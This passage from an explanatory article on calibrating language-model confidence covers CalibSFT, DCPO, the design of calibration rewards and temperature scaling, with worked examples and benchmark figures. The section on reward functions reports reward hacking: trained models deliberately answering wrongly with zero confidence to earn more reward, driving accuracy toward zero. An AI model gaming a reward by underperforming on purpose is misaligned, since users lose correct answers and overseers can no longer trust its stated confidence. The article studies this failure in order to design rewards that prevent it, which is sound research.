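CalibSFT alone cut the ECE by nearly half on general questions, but the AUROC also fell. The model had become less confident overall, and its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than before. Reinforcement learning corrected this. All five forms that Wang, Luo and colleagues tested had a lower average ECE and a higher AUROC when they started from CalibSFT than when they didn't.

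### Conflicts between accuracy and calibration

Training a model for accuracy and calibration at once can reduce its accuracy. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the gradients for the two goals point in opposing directions when a model is overconfident. They assume that right responses have higher confidence than wrong ones on average. Under that assumption, making right responses more likely raises the model's average confidence, but better calibration would require lowering it.

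The argument leaves out the rise in accuracy. Suppose half of a model's responses are right, with confidence 0.9, and half are wrong, with confidence 0.8. Average confidence is 0.85, which is 0.35 above accuracy. If training raises the share of right responses to 60%, average confidence rises to 0.86, but the gap shrinks to 0.26. Moving probability from wrong to right responses can never raise average confidence by more than it raises accuracy, because confidence lies between 0 and 1. The paper's proof treats accuracy as fixed when calculating the calibration gradient, so it does not establish that the goals must conflict.

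They may still interfere in practice, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the confidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues propose a method called DCPO that separates the two signals. The model writes its reasoning and answer first and its confidence afterwards. The reward for correctness applies only to the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward for calibration applies only to the confidence tokens. These are the averages for Qwen3-8B on five mathematics benchmarks:

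| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, without stating confidence | 60.4 | 0.248 |
| GRPO, stating confidence | 57.4 | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5 | 0.139 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3 | 0.258 |
| DCPO | 60.8 | 0.128 |

The ECE in the first row uses token probabilities. Removing the separation lowered DCPO's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points and doubled its ECE, which is the best evidence that the signals interfere. The comparison with RLCR is less clear, because RLCR scored 3.9 points below the GRPO model without stated confidence but only 0.9 points below the GRPO model with stated confidence.

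Wang, Luo and colleagues found no such drop in accuracy with the same model family. On their mathematics benchmarks, RLCR scored 65.3% and DCPO 64.7%, both slightly above the 64.2% from reinforcement learning on correctness alone.

The form of the reward can create a much larger conflict. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, point out that a model can sometimes get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose. If the reward is only the negative squared error of the model's confidence, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a perfect score. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B with this reward, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

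Adding a reward of 1 for a right answer solves the problem if the calibration penalty is not too large. Suppose the model would be right with probability $p$ and states this confidence honestly. If the squared error has a weight of $k$, its expected reward is

$$p - k\,p(1-p)$$

With $k = 1$, as in RLCR, the expected reward is $p^2$, which always rises with the chance of being right. With $k = 2$ it is $p(2p - 1)$, which is negative when $p$ is between 0 and 0.5. A wrong answer given with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model does better by deliberately giving such an answer to every question it would probably get wrong.

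The experiments fit this calculation. On the hardest questions in a version of HotpotQA with some of the source texts missing, Qwen2.5-3B scored 21.0% after training on correctness alone, 20.3% with $k = 1$ and 9.6% with $k = 2$. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell below 0.1% with $k = 2$, while with $k = 1$ it was at most 2.1 percentage points lower than after training on correctness alone.

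Tan and colleagues also note that DCPO's calibration reward is not proper, because it uses the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. As in CalibSFT, the target mixes the success rate with the correctness of the individual response. With equal weights and a success rate of 0.3, the targets would again be 0.65 for a correct response and 0.15 for an incorrect one. A model that could not distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones would get the highest average reward by always stating 0.15, half its actual success rate. Separating the rewards protects accuracy, but the confidence reward still needs to be proper.

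### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling takes much less compute and does not change the trained weights. Developers divide all the logits by a single temperature, which they choose by minimising the NLL on held-out data. In the French example, a temperature of 2 reduces the probability of "Paris" from 0.83 to 0.58, but greedy decoding still gives the same text.

Temperature scaling is a good remedy for one kind of overconfidence. If repeated training has doubled every logit and changed nothing else, a temperature of 2 restores the original probabilities. Developers need only fit one extra parameter on a small held-out set.

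A single temperature cannot correct errors of different sizes. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.95 in all its answers to arithmetic and history questions, but is right 95% of the time in arithmetic and 60% in history. If every question has two options, the logits differ by 2.94 in both subjects. Calibration requires a temperature of 1 for arithmetic and about 7.3 for history. With equal numbers of questions, the NLL is lowest at a temperature of about 2.4, which gives every answer a confidence of 0.775. The overall ECE is then zero, because 77.5% of all the answers are right, but the model is underconfident in arithmetic and overconfident in history. Because the logit differences are equal, dividing them by any single temperature leaves the model equally confident in both subjects.

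The same limit applies to models that reason before answering and are then nearly certain of the final label. Temperature scaling can lower the label's probability, but it adds no information about which answers are wrong.

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* reports that using a single temperature worked better than using a small network that sets a different temperature for each token. The comparison covered short factual questions and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. For Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD, the spread of the answers over these groups distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.569 before any correction, 0.579 with a temperature for each token and 0.780 with a single temperature. The researchers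 argue that the per-token method overfits to filler words, which are common in the calibration data but have little to do with the meaning of an answer.

A single temperature also depends on the data used to choose it. In Parikh and colleagues' experiments, temperature scaling reduced the average ECE of the SFT models from 0.251 to 0.242 when training and test questions came from the same task. For models trained on MMLU, it raised the ECE on four of the five other tasks, and the average rose from 0.258 to 0.320. The researchers also used the new temperature to sample the reasoning and the answers, which changed the models' accuracy, so these figures don't isolate the effect of rescaling confidence.
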